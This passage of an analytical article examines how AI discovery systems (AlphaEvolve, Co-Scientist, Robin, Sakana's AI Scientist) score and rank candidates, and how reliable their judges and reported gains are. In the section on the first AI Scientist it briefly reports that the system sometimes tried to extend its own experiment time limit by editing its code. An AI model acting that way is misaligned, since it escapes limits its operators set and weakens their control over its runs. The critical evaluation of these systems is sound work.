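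There is better evidence that the results of the compiler work carry over. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) evolved a rule for inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger, but it can also make it smaller by exposing code that the compiler can then delete. The evaluator compiled an internal Google search application with each candidate rule and measured the size of the result. The compiler checks that each replacement is legal before it applies the rule, so a poor rule can make the program too large but not incorrect.

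Chen and colleagues then tested the winning rule on versions of the application from four consecutive months. The program was 5.75% to 5.95% smaller than with the compiler's standard rule. This consistency matters because the rule is fixed code, which doesn't adapt as the software around it changes. Across more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, which is probably the source of the "nearly 9%" in the impact report.

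But Google was already using a neural network for these decisions, and it achieved 8.52% on the same programs. The new rule makes programs only about 0.3% smaller than that network does. Its main advantage may be that it is 143 lines of ordinary code that engineers can read and maintain. Chen and colleagues describe it as deployable but don't report that Google has deployed it.

Improving speed was harder than reducing size because speed measurements are noisy and each one requires running a large program. One search stalled at 2.4% slower than the standard rule, and another, with a newer Gemini model, also failed to beat it after about a week. When Chen and colleagues started the newer model from the earlier search's best rule, it reached a 0.61% speed-up.

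There is no comparable paper on the Spanner result. Spanner periodically merges its stored files, so it writes more data than users ask it to store. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for merging and reduced the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 bytes for every byte requested, it would now write 8. Google DeepMind gives neither the actual ratio nor the conditions under which it measured the change.

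*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes the steps between a winning score and a release more fully. The paper is about software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs only after checking that it gave correct results. One check encrypted random data, ran the candidate's code on it, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer.

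For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator also used a hidden test set, which made it harder for candidates to reproduce expected answers without computing them. However, the evaluator used this set to reject candidates during the search, so it was not a separate final test of the winner.

Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for a central operation in the other scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. It also sped up two operations in the scheme with the hidden tests by factors of 1.31 and 1.18. A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the software library. An automatic check that the old and new code always behave identically could reduce this work, but the paper describes such a check as an unsolved research problem.

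### Selling the search to other companies

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for customers on 9 December 2025. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, when *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) named BASF, JetBrains and Kinaxis among the early adopters.

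Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius set out a process for customers in which the step after the search is to deploy the result "directly into your production workloads". The process has no separate step for testing the winner on fresh data, so customers have to add one themselves. A director of engineering at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." The company reports a performance improvement of 15% to 20%.

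Customers' results are at different stages. FM Logistic reports warehouse routes 10.4% more efficient than its already optimised ones, saving staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Klarna reports that it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Kinaxis improved some measures of forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and reduced running time by over 90%, but describes these results as early tests on benchmark data. The chip-maker Infineon and Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe promising first experiments without giving figures.

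A score can reflect what a mistake costs the business. Coolblue's score for sales forecasts combined accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full 28, and added a strict penalty for underestimating demand because the company wants to keep enough stock. AlphaEvolve reduced the forecast error by more than 5%, but the testimonial doesn't state whether the improvement held up on later sales.

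Summaries of these results can be more flattering than the originals. The May impact report says the advertising group WPP achieved accuracy gains of 10%, but WPP's data scientist gives a range of 5% to 10% across different uses.

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that every performance figure in the July announcement came from Google or a customer, with no independent benchmarks. Google also chose which results to publish.

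The figures for Borg, Gemini training, attention and Spanner are Google's own, and the published accounts cite no outside check. The research papers have university co-authors, but they worked with Google on the projects. Outsiders could repeat some of the cache experiments, because the simulator and the Google workloads are public. They could also try the published scheduling function on other companies' data, but confirming the 0.7% figure would require access to Google's fleet.

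## How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses language-model judges to compare hypotheses two at a time, because a hypothesis can't be run like a program. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about the first version, describes how these comparisons guide the search.

A scientist starts a run by giving Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, and can attach constraints or hundreds of papers. Co-Scientist turns this input into a short list of criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, which the judges use later. A supervisor then divides the work among six agents, each a copy of Gemini with its own instructions.

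### Six agents and one loop

The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may build on papers it finds on the web, or simulate a discussion in which several experts propose ideas, criticise them and settle on one. It can also find smaller testable assumptions and combine them into a full hypothesis.

The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal referee would. In a quick first review, without web access, it discards ideas that are clearly flawed, unsafe or unoriginal. It gives the rest a full review against the literature. In a deeper review, the agent splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. A false assumption counts against the hypothesis only if the rest of the hypothesis depends on it. The agent can also work through a proposed mechanism step by step to find where it might fail, although this relies on Gemini's ability to predict how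 the biology would behave.

The ranking agent runs the tournament. Each new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1,200. In each match, Gemini receives the research goal, the criteria, the two hypotheses and their reviews, and must finish by naming the better hypothesis. The prompt instructs Gemini to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because scores from different reviews may not be comparable.

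Gemini decides matches between lower-ranked hypotheses in a single answer. It simulates a debate among a panel of experts only for top-ranked hypotheses, because debates take more computation. A debate usually lasts three to five turns and never more than ten. Gemini summarises both hypotheses, raises questions and criticisms, and then gives a verdict. Gottweis and colleagues use debates partly to reduce ordering bias, a judge's tendency to favour a hypothesis because of its position in the prompt.

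The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the ranking agent choose which pairs to compare. Similar hypotheses are more likely to be paired, and new or highly ranked ones get priority. Two drugs that act on the same pathway are probably easier to compare than a drug and a theory about gene transfer. But few matches may connect one group of similar hypotheses with another, which would make rating differences between the groups less reliable.

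The evolution agent then makes new hypotheses from the leading ones. It combines or simplifies them, uses the literature to fill gaps in them, or makes them more practical to test. It can also propose ideas that deliberately differ from the existing ones. Each new hypothesis has to compete in the tournament and never overwrites the original, so a bad revision can't replace the good hypothesis it came from.

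The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and writes a summary of recurring criticisms. The system adds this feedback to the other agents' prompts in the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a brain-disease drug that can't pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews mention this problem, the summary can prompt the reflection agent to check for it in every review. The meta-review agent also writes an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses, which the generation agent uses to find unexplored directions.

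The evolution agent creates new hypotheses from the tournament's winners, and the judges' criticisms become instructions for writing the next hypotheses. Scientists can also add their own reviews or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament.

### What happens to the ratings after a match

The Elo system starts with a prediction. If hypothesis A has rating *R*_A and hypothesis B has rating *R*_B, the expected result for A is

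E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the probability that A wins. After the match, A's new rating is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S − E)

Here *S* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose a hypothesis rated 1,200 is compared with one rated 1,400. The 200-point difference gives 10^0.5, or about 3.16, so the lower-rated hypothesis has an expected result *E* of 1/4.16, or about 0.24. If it wins, and *K* is 32 for illustration, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and its rating rises to 1,224. The higher-rated hypothesis had an expected result of 0.76 and scored 0, so it loses the same 24 points and drops to 1,376. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won instead, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the other would have lost the same amount.

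Each match moves points between two hypotheses without changing their combined total. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, so the average stays at 1,200 however good the hypotheses are. If every hypothesis improved by the same amount and the judge still picked the same winners, the ratings would not change.

A hypothesis's rating can also rise without any change to the hypothesis. If a hypothesis wins nine out of ten matches against opponents rated 1,200, its rating will rise towards about 1,580, the level at which the formula predicts a 90% chance of winning. It gains those 380 points because its early ratings were too low for its win rate. A rising top rating therefore shows that a hypothesis wins more comparisons, not that its absolute quality has risen.

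### Do later hypotheses get better?

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether hypotheses improved as the system kept running, using 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by when the system produced them, then recorded each group's best rating and the average of its ten highest. Both measures rose from the earliest group to the latest, which the researchers interpret as a sign that more computation leads to better hypotheses.

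This is better evidence than one rating climbing over time, because early and late hypotheses are in the same tournament. It suggests that the judge prefers the later ones. But the system wrote those with the judge's earlier criticisms in its prompts, so the ratings can't show whether they are better science or simply avoid what Gemini tends to criticise.

The same problem affects a comparison with other sources of ideas. Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult research goals and their own best guesses at solutions. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in the tournament with answers from five other language models. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually achieved higher ratings than all of them. Co-Scientist also raised the ratings of the experts' guesses when it used them as starting points.

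Co-Scientist had an advantage here because it had refined its hypotheses using feedback from this kind of judge, while the experts had written theirs without it. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the rating may favour qualities that don't match accuracy or scientists' preferences. Checking the rating requires an outside measure of quality.

### Correct answers and expert opinions

Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's ratings with its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. They gave the system questions from the hardest part of the set as research goals, grouped its responses into rating bands 50 points wide, and calculated the share of correct responses in each band.

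Easy questions could have filled the higher rating bands and distorted the result. To gauge how hard the questions in each band were, the researchers had Gemini answer each question 32 times without the rest of the system. They report that higher-rated responses were generally more accurate. The top-rated response to a question was correct 78.4% of the time.

This is evidence that the ratings contain some information about correctness. However, the 78.4% doesn't by itself show how much the tournament contributed, because Co-Scientist may also have written better responses to begin with. A direct test would compare the top-rated response with a randomly chosen one for the same question. GPQA responses are also easier to judge than new hypotheses, because GPQA questions have settled answers that a language model can often work out from existing knowledge, while nobody yet knows whether a new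 hypothesis is true.

Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 of their 15 open research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Its outputs scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

That lead could easily be due to chance. Four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5, and a difference of 0.14 is small for a comparison over only 11 goals. The experts also compared different systems, which doesn't test whether they would prefer Co-Scientist's higher-rated hypotheses to its lower-rated ones, and that preference is what matters for the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies to reach reliable conclusions.

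Six cancer specialists also assessed 78 proposals for using existing drugs against new cancers. They mostly agreed that the proposals were good on criteria such as significance, rigour and feasibility. But another oncologist had already removed implausible proposals and those outside the specialists' expertise, so the result reflects this screening as well as Co-Scientist's work.

### Results from the laboratory

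Laboratory experiments come closer to testing whether a hypothesis is true. Google's collaborators worked on leukaemia, liver fibrosis and antimicrobial resistance. In all three projects, experts guided the system and set the experimental priorities. The table gives the results for the two projects that tested possible treatments.

| Project | What experts chose from | What they tested | Positive results |
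|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 drugs | 3 drugs |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | A ranked list of candidates | 3 drugs | 1 drug |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 top-ranked hypotheses | Drugs against 3 targets | Drugs against 2 targets |

The leukaemia project concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked the first five drugs for their likely effects on pathways involved in the disease. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, while the other two did not.

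The tournament may not have produced the list of 30. For the wider cancer project, Gottweis and colleagues ranked pairs of drugs and cancers by combining Co-Scientist's review score with a public database's estimate of how likely cancer cells are to depend on a particular gene. They kept only pairs with a review score of at least 4 out of 5 and a database score of at least 0.99. If the leukaemia candidates came from this ranking, we can learn little about Elo ratings from their success.

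The second group is a better test of originality. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for new candidates without using the database or expert feedback. Experts then chose the top three drugs on its ranked list that had no earlier laboratory or clinical data in this leukaemia. One of them, KIRA6, reduced measured survival in three types of leukaemia cell. The concentration that halved survival was 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive type and 817 nanomolar in the least sensitive. Co-Scientist's review rated the idea as only moderately novel because other researchers had already studied the drug's target in leukaemia.

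In the liver project, experts selected three hypotheses about chemical changes that affect which genes are active. Drugs against two of the three proposed targets reduced signs of fibrosis, or scarring, in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. Google Cloud's slide deck *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) is less precise. It describes three new targets and says that experiments validated "these hypotheses".

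These results show that experts can find worthwhile experiments in Co-Scientist's output. They don't show that its ranking helped, because the reported tests cover only candidates near the top of the lists. Testing some low-ranked candidates too, without telling the laboratory which were which, would provide a comparison. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether three successes out of five is better than experts would have achieved by choosing from an unranked list. Success in cells also doesn't mean a drug would help patients.

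In the antimicrobial resistance project, by contrast, the researchers already knew the answer. They had discovered, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protective shells and use tails from different viruses to enter new hosts. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a one-page background document and two earlier papers, and asked why this kind of DNA appears in so many species. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery.

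This is the closest example to a direct success for the ranking, because the correct hypothesis came first among several plausible directions. The others included different ways for the DNA to enter cells or insert itself into a genome. But this was a single question, chosen by people who knew it had an interesting answer, and the background material pointed the system to the right part of the literature. Testing the system on a series of unpublished results, including dull and negative ones, would show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

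### From the preprint to *Nature*

The 2026 *Nature* paper covers the same three medical areas as the preprint. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, describes a system still built with Gemini 2.0 and reports drug combinations for leukaemia in addition to the preprint's single drugs. The evidence for these treatments again comes from cell lines, and the researchers still call for rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

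The press release says Co-Scientist "uncovered" genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance. The preprint uses "recapitulated", which is more accurate because the researchers already had the result.

Google DeepMind lists the same six agents in its announcement of the paper. The system now also consults specialised databases of chemicals and proteins.

Both accounts present Co-Scientist as a partner for researchers rather than a replacement. That fits the laboratory work, in which people chose the problems, selected most of the candidates and interpreted the results. The experiments therefore tested the tournament and the experts' judgment together.

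### Robin's ranking of assays and drugs

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that uses the results of real experiments to guide its next proposals. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin first proposed ten disease mechanisms and a laboratory test for each. A language-model judge compared reports on these proposals in pairs, and Robin chose the top-ranked test. It then proposed 30 existing drugs, which the judge ranked the same way.

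Robin uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to turn these comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each candidate a strength, and the probability that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* is

P = s_i/(s_i + s_j)

A candidate with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. If each strength is 10^(R/400), where *R* is an Elo rating, the Elo formula gives the same prediction.

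Co-Scientist updates its Elo ratings after every match, so the final values can depend on the order of the matches. Robin collects the comparisons first, then finds the ratings that best fit all of them together. Robin's method suits a fixed list of drugs, while Elo makes it easier to keep adding new hypotheses, as Co-Scientist does.

With up to 25 candidates, Robin compares every possible pair, which takes at most 300 comparisons. For longer lists, it picks 300 pairs at random. With 30 drugs, it compares 300 of the 435 possible pairs, so each drug takes part in an average of 20 comparisons.

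Robin also uses one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to generate hypotheses and another, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to compare them. This may reduce any tendency for a model to favour its own style. FutureHouse asked experts to compare some of Robin's drug proposals, then had a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Claude's prompt based on the experts' choices.

Ghareeb and colleagues found that an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the overlap expected by chance. When a pair was repeated, the judge chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

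Consistency helps in a tournament, but a judge can be consistently wrong. The judge's agreement with experts is also partly explained by its prompt, which came from expert choices. The experts are themselves an unreliable standard, since they gave the same answer only 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips.

The researchers first tested the top five candidates in the drug ranking. One was Y-27632, a chemical that helped retinal cells clear away debris, although a paper in Robin's literature search had already reported a similar effect. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that works the same way as Y-27632.

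This feedback from experiments is an advantage over a tournament based only on text, but the system that analyses the experiments can also make mistakes. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the methods as similar apart from a background correction that made little difference, which leaves the gap unexplained. Both analyses support some benefit, but if a search uses effect sizes to choose its next experiments, an error this large could lead to poor choices.

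*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This is a slight overstatement, because the researchers replaced the material Robin had suggested for the debris test with fluorescent beads, which were easier to obtain. FutureHouse reports in a May 2026 update that the *Nature* paper on Robin includes further tests in retinal cells from human donor tissue.

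### When people carry out the ideas

Robin's judge and the cancer specialists both assessed proposals before anyone had tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable such assessments are. In an earlier study, experts had judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system that produced the model's ideas generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and ranked them in an automated Swiss tournament, which pairs entrants with similar records.

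For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea about how to use language models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. These reviewers could see the experimental results, unlike the experts who had rated the original proposals.

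The table shows the average scores out of ten.

| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first but lower at the end, and their scores fell significantly more on each one. The final differences between the two groups are less certain, because none were statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, although some were when they counted each review separately.

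The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, experts often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea had proposed using a dataset that didn't exist.

Changes during the work explain only a small part of the drop. In six AI projects, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, usually to save time and money. Removing these projects didn't change the main result. Otherwise, the researchers kept the proposed method and changed details such as the choice of data.

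The early scores predicted the later ones poorly, which is the most important result for a tournament. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to do worse, though with 24 ideas this could be chance.

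If these results apply more widely, a judge could match expert opinion perfectly and still be poor at finding ideas that work. The study covers only one kind of computer research and an older model, so its results may not hold for biomedical hypotheses. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict experimental outcomes, or feeding actual outcomes back into the search. Robin already feeds outcomes back on a small scale, but each round requires laboratory work, which takes far longer than a debate between language models.

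## Reviewers and tree search in the AI Scientist systems

Sakana AI's AI Scientist runs machine learning experiments, which are programs that can finish within an hour or two, so its search gets experimental results far sooner than Robin's. The first version turns nearly every idea it can into a paper. The second has a language model pick the most promising experiment from a group, without keeping ratings. Neither version holds a tournament, but in both, the Automated Reviewer scores the finished papers on a fixed scale.

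### The first version

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts each run with working code for a small experiment, such as training a language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposes research ideas that build on this code and rates each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature and discards ideas too similar to earlier work.

For each remaining idea, the system runs up to five experiments in order and retries a failed one up to four times. Each experiment has a time limit, which the system sometimes tried to extend by editing the code. The system then writes a paper, at a total cost of about $10 to $15.

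In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Claude's own novelty check rejected only two of its 51 ideas. Failed experiments eliminated another 11, and the remaining 38 became complete papers.

The system can add review scores to its archive of ideas, so that later ideas can build on well-reviewed papers. In the reported runs, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, which let them run more work in parallel but meant that the scores did not affect what the system tried next.

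### What the Automated Reviewer reads

The 2024 reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the text of the finished PDF and filled in a form based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The form has fields for strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It also includes an overall score, the reviewer's confidence and a decision to accept or reject.

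GPT-4o wrote five reviews of each paper, using one human review as an example and reconsidering its answer over five rounds. It then acted as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and combined the five reviews into one. Each review cost 25 to 50 cents.

Because the reviewer doesn't receive the code, it can miss errors that affect the results. One paper proposed a diffusion model with separate branches for overall shape and local detail. Because of a coding mistake, a layer intended to enlarge the input to the local branch had almost no effect. The review included a request for more explanation of this layer but didn't identify the mistake. The reviewer still rejected the paper, with a score of 5, partly because the experiments used only simple two-dimensional data.

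### How its verdicts compare with human decisions

For the 2026 *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues switched the reviewer to a newer OpenAI model, o4-mini. The table compares the two reviewers with ICLR's decisions. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
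|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, its own decision (2022 papers) | 70% | 60% | 4% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 or more (2022 papers) | 66% | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini (2017–2024 papers) | 65% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini (2025 papers) | 63% | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because conferences reject most papers. Rejecting every paper would have been 59% accurate on the 2022 set and 65% on the 2017–2024 set, and the latter equals o4-mini's result. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so rejecting everything scores 50%.

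The 2024 paper also reports that the automated reviewer's scores correlated more strongly with the average human score (0.18) than two human reviewers' scores did with each other (0.14). This comparison favours the automated reviewer because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's score. If any two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, one human reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others.

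On the 2025 papers, o4-mini has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, but its leniency is a problem in a search, where most candidates are poor. Suppose only 5 of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At the error rates in the table, the human committee would accept about 2 of the good papers and 16 of the others. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 4 good papers and 49 others.

A small change to the prompt can make the reviewer much stricter. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues told o4-mini to reject papers when uncertain. It then accepted 18% of the rejected papers, down from 45%, but it also rejected 41% of the accepted papers, up from 15%. They kept the original prompt because balanced accuracy barely changed. That choice is reasonable for imitating a conference, but the stricter prompt would be a better filter for a large pool of weak papers.

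The choice of reviewer also changes the scores substantially. In 2024, the diffusion papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.82, and the best received a 6, roughly the average for accepted NeurIPS papers. The 2026 paper reports an average of 2.97 and a maximum of 4 for what seem to be largely the same papers, and its highest reported score for any paper from the first version of the system is 5. This undermines the 2024 claim that the system could write papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference.

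The two reviewers did rank the four language models that wrote the diffusion papers in the same order, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Llama 3.1 last. Their scores may therefore be more useful for comparing sets of papers than for deciding whether a paper is good enough to publish.

### The tree search, step by step

The second version needs only a description of a research topic. A language model proposes ideas, searching the literature as it does so, and writes the code from scratch. Yamada and colleagues divide the experiments into four stages:

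1. building a working prototype;
2. tuning settings such as the learning rate;
3. running the main experiments;
4. running ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to find out which ones matter.

Each stage has its own tree search. A node in the tree is one attempted experiment, together with its code, results, plots and feedback.

To create a node, a language model writes a plan and a program, which the system runs immediately. If the program crashes, the system labels the node buggy and saves the error message. If it finishes, the system plots the results and a vision-language model checks the plots. If it finds a problem, such as a missing legend, the node is also labeled buggy. All other nodes are non-buggy.

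The system then selects several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it chooses a buggy node and prompts a language model to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses among the non-buggy nodes based on their results and plots, and a language model writes an improved version of the chosen experiment as a new child node. The cycle then repeats.

The probability of choosing a buggy node was 1.0 in the runs for the workshop submission and 0.2 in later runs. The settings also limit a chain of repairs to three or four levels, so that the search doesn't use its whole budget on one broken program.

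The buggy label covers both crashed programs and sound experiments with unclear graphs, and both go back for repair. An experiment with a serious design error can still count as non-buggy if its code runs and its plots look right.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage, and the search drops the other branches. The system then repeats the winning experiment with different random seeds to calculate the average and spread of its results. The repeat runs give a fairer estimate of the winner's performance, but they happen after the choice, so a lucky run may already have beaten a better experiment.

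Unlike in AlphaEvolve, the language model also chooses the performance measures, immediately after it proposes the idea. It may pick a measure that doesn't test its hypothesis.

### Where a judge steers and where it only grades

Most of the second version's judges affect the search or the draft, while the Automated Reviewer only scores the result.

| Point in the process | Judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|
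| Idea | Language model with literature search | Revises or discards ideas |
| Experiment run | Code | Sends crashed programs for repair |
| Plots | Vision-language model | Sends nodes with faulty plots for repair |
| Next node to extend | GPT-4o | Directs the search |
| End of a stage | Language model | Keeps one node and drops the rest |
| Draft paper | Language model and vision-language model | Prompts revisions |
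| Finished paper | Automated Reviewer | Gives a score and a decision |

A single verdict at the end of a stage in the AI Scientist's tree search can eliminate every branch but the chosen one. An odd verdict in Co-Scientist's Elo tournament has less effect, because it shifts a hypothesis's rating by only a few points and later matches can correct it. But the AI Scientist's judge has better evidence, since it receives measurements from experiments instead of only arguments about them.

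Co-Scientist's tournament ranks competing hypotheses, while each search tree contains different experiments on one idea. A tournament can also rank machine-learning ideas. The system that generated the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study used one to rank thousands of them before people carried any out.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a later system that gives its reviewer more influence. An AI reviewer comments on a paper and another part of the system revises it, producing up to five new versions. If the reviewer rewards the wrong changes, a better writer will make those changes more effectively. The researchers therefore tested the reviewer before relying on its scores, partly by comparing it with conference reviews on 650 ICLR papers. They also set aside some reviews for evaluation and never showed them to the part that writes the revisions.

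### Better models and larger searches

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to test whether newer language models write better papers. They compared models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and found that scores rose with release date. The trend was statistically significant, and papers from the most recent models approached the borderline for workshop acceptance. But each model's average came from only three or six papers, based on three ideas.

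They also varied the total number of nodes in the last two stages from 4 to 32, and larger searches produced higher-scoring papers. For each size, the system wrote six papers and the reviewer scored each one five times, which gave 30 scores. The error bars treat these as 30 separate samples, but repeated scores for one paper only show how consistent the reviewer is, so the error bars probably understate the uncertainty.

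Both improvements are in scores from the same language-model judge. Its only input is the finished manuscript, so the higher scores may reflect clearer writing as well as better research. They are encouraging, but a review by experts who could inspect the code would be a stronger test.

### The workshop submission

In the most prominent outside test, Sakana AI submitted three papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about negative results and unexpected problems in deep learning. It received 43 submissions, including Sakana's three. Sakana AI calls this phase the "Turing Test" of science, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

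The organisers and ICLR's leaders had agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved it. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

The successful paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if its withdrawal had not been planned.

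The table shows how much material people chose from before submission:

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise | 25, shared | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

These figures come from the 2026 paper, but Yamada and colleagues had earlier described a pool of only about 40 ideas. In the 2026 paper, people chose by fit with the workshop's topic, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues instead reported that the team picked the best manuscript for each idea by its coherence and scientific quality. Choosing that way would raise the chance of acceptance more than the criteria in the 2026 paper would.

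People did the filtering, though nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers without it. It would have, but when a system produces one acceptable paper among dozens, a capable judge still has to find that paper. The team acknowledges that it tested whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so.

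With its usual conference prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. With a prompt adjusted for workshops, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since choosing one of the three papers at random would give the same result a third of the time.

The successful paper also had problems that the published human reviews don't mention. It tested whether a neural network would generalise better if training penalised large changes between the representations of successive inputs, and found no clear benefit. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, which makes the results unreliable.

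The paper also described the method unclearly. The penalty applied to the network's input representations, but one reviewer summarized it as applying to the hidden state, which is the network's running memory of the sequence. Another reviewer gave a confidence rating that means they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider blind peer review a weak test of AI systems. They cite the NeurIPS experiments, which suggest that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the review process were repeated. Developers could also submit many papers and report only the successes. Sakana AI avoided this selective reporting by disclosing all three of its submissions.

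### When the original authors grade the work

Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who already knew the research question well. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a model has seen.

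The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for language-model use and separate funds for computing. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering with little help and proposed reasonable hypotheses, but gave up on them after tests with small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signals existed.

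The agents also received AI reviews. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but it mostly gave weak rejections to papers the experts rejected firmly. It identified many of the faults the experts later found, but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the research.

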